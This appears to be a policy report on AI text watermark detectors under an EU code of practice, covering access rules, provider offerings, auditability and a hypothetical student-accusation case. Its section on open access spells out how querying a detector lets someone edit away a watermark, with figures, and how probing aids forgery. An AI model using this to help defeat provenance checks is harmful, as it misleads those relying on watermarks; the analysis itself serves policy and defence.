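Signatories of the Code must offer detection free of charge, and must open it to the general public if the public may encounter the content. They can run an online service, release software or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. However, a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run. Newsrooms, researchers, educational institutions, civil society groups and the authorities never have to pay.

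The rules for free-form text are looser. Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories restrict access to a text-watermark detector that may give misleading or low-confidence results, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it. These experts include fact-checkers, law enforcement and the groups that never have to pay. A university can therefore qualify, but a student it accuses of using AI has no right to use the detector.

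This restriction must be temporary and end when more reliable methods become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date or level of accuracy for this. *Watermarking* points out that this gives providers a questionable incentive. A weak detector justifies restricted access, and the provider partly controls how good the detector becomes.

Anyone who runs a check can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result. The copy must contain a hash of the submitted content, a timestamp and a link or other identifier for the detector. Other people can then confirm which content the detector examined and that nobody has altered the result.

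### What people can check in December 2026

All three companies with a known text watermark offer the public more help with files than with text.

| Provider | Text | Images, audio and video |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private preview for eligible organisations and some business customers | Free checker for the signed metadata on Claude's files |
| OpenAI | Vetted researchers and professional bodies can apply | Public checker for images and audio |
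| Google | Not in the public detector | Public detector for content from Google and three partners |

Anthropic's preview is open to the groups that the Code treats as experts, who apply through an online form. Anthropic says it plans to expand access but gives no date. Its free checker matters less because editors can repeat the check with another company's C2PA software, which they can't do for the text watermark.

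OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found OpenAI's watermark, according to the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). It doesn't identify the user or reveal their prompts. OpenAI also lets developers build its image and audio checks into their own software, within usage limits that organisations can apply to raise.

Google has gradually given more people access to its detector for images, audio and video. According to the EBU, Google first used it internally, gave it to journalists and other early testers in 2025, and then built it into Gemini, Chrome and Google Search. The new public site doesn't accept text, although Google DeepMind's *SynthID* page still invited people to upload a "text snippet" in November 2025. It isn't clear from public information how a newsroom can now check text from Gemini.

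The Code appears to allow these restrictions on text detectors, as long as experts who apply actually get access. But the providers decide who counts as an expert, and the Code sets no deadline for answering applications.

### Why open access can weaken a watermark

A detector that anyone can query also helps people who want to remove the mark. They can change a few words, check the text again and stop as soon as the detector finds nothing.

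Take the 400-token text from the one-layer example, which has an expected z of 5, and a detector that flags scores above about 2.3. If someone replaces a share *δ* of the tokens at random, and each replacement spoils five positions, a formula in *Watermarking* implies:

expected z = 5 × (1 − *δ*)⁵

After the person has replaced 14% of the tokens, the expected z is about 2.3, and the text escapes detection about half of the time. Someone who can query the detector can see when the text has escaped and stop editing. Someone who can't would have to replace about a third of the tokens to reduce the chance of detection to 5%. Keeping the detector private more than doubles the editing needed, which matters to a person who wants to keep the text mostly as it is.

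Restricting access to a detector does much less to stop someone who has another model rewrite the whole text, because they don't need a detector to know that this usually works.

Open access to a detector can also help forgers. They can submit many texts and compare the results to learn which word choices the key favours, especially if the detector returns an exact score. In the European Commission's study, a mark's reliability includes how hard it is to learn and forge.

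Providers can reduce both risks without shutting out the public. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to limit how many queries each user can make. Google's public detector bars bulk queries. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. Similar query limits on a text detector would let a reader check one suspicious letter but slow down anyone testing hundreds of edited versions. Determined attackers could open several accounts to get around the limits, though.

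The better argument for keeping text detectors closed is that people may misunderstand them. A teacher who pastes in a 150-word answer may not know how often the detector is wrong at that length. Letting only experts use the detectors prevents some of these mistakes, but universities are on the list of experts and can make them too. Reporting error rates with each result and including an "inconclusive" category would probably prevent more mistakes than restricting access.

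### Why outsiders can't verify a provider's claims

The owner of a detector sets its threshold, decides who can use the detector and answers complaints about its results. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the failure of governance is the lack of outside verification, not watermarking itself. They sort the claims that users and companies made in August by what it would take to settle them.

Outsiders could immediately check one of Anthropic's claims, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens to Claude's text. Anyone can inspect the text for hidden characters and count the tokens on a bill, and such checks have supported the claim.

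Outsiders need the provider's help to check claims about quality and detection, because they can't learn how strongly Anthropic applies its own version by testing the published SynthID-Text code.

Anthropic's claim that nobody can trace a text to a user is even harder to verify. A provider could give each customer a separate key and then identify the customer by finding the key that matches, without hiding a name or number in the text. There is no sign that Anthropic does this, but Nemecek and colleagues argue that only an audit of how it assigns keys could rule it out.

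They propose five requirements, and the Code already covers part of some of them.

| Requirement | Who could meet it | What the Code already provides |
|---|---|---|
| Release comparable outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports scores | The provider | Error-rate tests, but no duty to release outputs or scores |
| Disclose the watermark's settings, including when it switches off and for how much output | The provider | Compliance documents for authorities that request them |
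| Let accredited auditors examine keys and detection, and create a way to dispute results outside the company | An independent body | Optional help from outside experts, and access for authorities |
| Test all watermarks under one protocol, with results for each language and content type | Researchers, standards bodies and the European Commission | Companies' own benchmarks until common ones exist |
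| Give all detectors a common interface | Providers together | A duty to connect detectors by February 2027 |

Nemecek and colleagues are too harsh when they write that the Code specifies none of these things. The Code sets a date for connecting detectors, and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce the AI Act) can demand access to a signatory's marking and detection systems. But the public may never see what the authorities find, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain. Their criticism is most justified on independent audits, which the Code leaves optional.

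The first two requirements would take a provider little work. It could switch the watermark off for a test to produce the comparable outputs, and its detector presumably calculates a score already. Nemecek and colleagues say that publishing the settings wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, since successful removal methods don't use them. Publishing scores is riskier, because they help forgers and people who edit text to escape detection. Giving access to accredited testers instead, which the researchers also suggest, would avoid most of that risk.

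Their argument is weaker for computer code. They say the duty to make output detectable covers code too, but the Commission's Guidelines exclude source code, so an unmarked program is poor evidence that a company has broken the law. Their concern that a provider may switch the watermark off without telling anyone still applies to other predictable text, such as lists of facts.

Outside verification has also become somewhat easier since Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September. Anthropic now admits independent researchers to its preview, and they could submit texts of known origin and measure error rates. No one appears to have published such a test yet. Anthropic doesn't say on its help page whether the preview returns a score or allows enough queries for a large study.

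### A certificate, a report and continued monitoring

*Watermarking*, published in October 2026, proposes a way for providers to record evidence that others can audit. Before releasing a system, the provider would prepare a certificate stating which model, detector and set of keys it had tested. The certificate would give error rates for different languages, subjects, text lengths and amounts of editing. It would also have to include bad results and list the kinds of text the detector isn't suitable for.

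For each check, the detector would compare the text's score with the scores of similar texts of known origin. Suppose the provider has 999 texts without the watermark and 999 with it. Two numbers determine the result:

- *p*₀ = (1 + number of unmarked texts that score at least as high) ÷ 1,000
- *p*₁ = (1 + number of marked texts that score at least as low) ÷ 1,000

If four unmarked texts score as high as the submitted text, *p*₀ is 0.5%. If 300 marked texts score as low, *p*₁ is about 30%. With limits of 1% for *p*₀ and 10% for *p*₁, the score is too high for an ordinary unmarked text but normal for a marked one, so the detector reports that the evidence supports a watermark. If 40 unmarked texts had scored as high, *p*₀ would be 4.1%, which is above its limit, so neither explanation would be ruled out and the result would be inconclusive.

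The signed report would contain both numbers, the raw score, the limits and the exact versions of the model and detector. It would also state whether the certificate covers that kind of text. It must never present any of these figures as the probability that AI wrote the text.

After release, the provider would monitor complaints, changes in typical scores and attempts to misuse the detector. A significant change to the model or detector would require new comparison texts and a new version number, so that nobody would apply the old error rates to the changed system.

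A simulation in *Watermarking* shows why the comparison texts have to be edited about as much as the text being tested. When an editor had changed 15% of a marked text's tokens but the provider compared it only with unedited texts, the detector wrongly rejected the watermark 80% to almost 100% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. Among marked texts of 200 tokens with 10% of the tokens changed, about two-thirds came out as inconclusive. The simulation used a simple one-layer watermark and random word replacements, so the figures don't describe Claude or Gemini. But they suggest that a detector designed to report uncertain results as inconclusive would often do so on short, edited text.

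The proposal complements the five requirements by specifying the evidence that a provider should produce, while Nemecek and colleagues focus on who should check it. Without an independent auditor, a signed report proves what the provider's detector returned, but not that the provider chose fair comparison texts.

### A student accused because of one positive result

Suppose a university submits a student's 600-word essay to Anthropic's detector, which finds a watermark. The university allows AI proofreading but forbids AI-written essays. The student says they wrote the essay and asked Claude to correct the grammar.

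The positive result is some evidence against light proofreading, which Anthropic expects will often go undetected. But it doesn't show which of the two accounts is true, because the student may have asked for corrections and received a thorough rewrite.

An exact score would help. The essay is about 800 tokens long. In the one-layer example with two equally likely choices, the expected results at a 1% false-positive rate would be:

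| Tokens that Claude chose | Expected z | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 800 | 0 | 1% |
| 80 of 800 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 320 of 800 | 2.8 | 69% |
| 800 of 800 | 7.1 | Nearly 100% |

A few grammar corrections would be very unlikely to produce a z of 7. A z of 3 could come from substantial editing, or from an essay that Claude wrote with fewer free choices. If the university receives only the word "detected", it can't tell these cases apart.

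The student should ask for the signed result and check that its hash matches the essay they submitted. They should also ask what the false-positive rate is for essays of this length and how many essays the university checked. If a student writes 30 essays without AI during a degree and the university tests each one at a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 26%. A positive result from routine screening is therefore weaker evidence than a positive result for an essay that a teacher already had reason to suspect.

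The same key and words produce the same score, so running the detector again on the same essay wouldn't confirm the first result. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that there is no independent way to confirm the provider's result. A forensic detector uses a different method and could help reveal a chance match with the key. But these detectors also flag prose that AI has only polished, so a second positive wouldn't show that Claude wrote the essay.

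The best evidence probably comes from the student. Dated drafts and version history could show the essay developing over several days, notes could show where its ideas came from, and the conversation with Claude could show the original text beside the corrections. The university could also ask the student to explain the argument in person. A student who deleted the conversation and wrote the essay in one sitting would have much less evidence, even if they were telling the truth.

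Students who write in a second language may face this problem more often, because they may rely more on AI to translate or improve their writing. If a student used Claude to translate their own Portuguese essay, every paragraph of the translation would carry a watermark. Forensic detectors have a known bias against non-native English writers, but that bias doesn't automatically apply to watermark detectors.

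The student can contest the accusation through the university's appeal procedure. They could also ask an eligible researcher or civil society group to submit the early drafts to the detector. If the detector found a match in the final essay but not in the draft written before Claude's corrections, that would fit the student's account, although the detector would give the same result if it missed a watermark in the draft. Each additional draft also adds another chance of error, so the university and the student should agree in advance on what to test.

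Outside the university, nobody has a clear duty to settle the case. Signatories must correct substantiated faults that other people report, which could improve Anthropic's detector without clearing this student. A market surveillance authority could inspect the detector, but only to decide whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want people to be able to dispute a result without relying solely on the company that produced it.

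For now, the university has to weigh the evidence under its own rules and the applicable law. Li Xiang, the lead author of the paper on OpenAI's text watermark, told 樊 that a watermark can give investigators a lead but can't show how much of a text AI wrote. A university that punished the student on the detector's result alone would be relying on that result to show how much of the text AI wrote.
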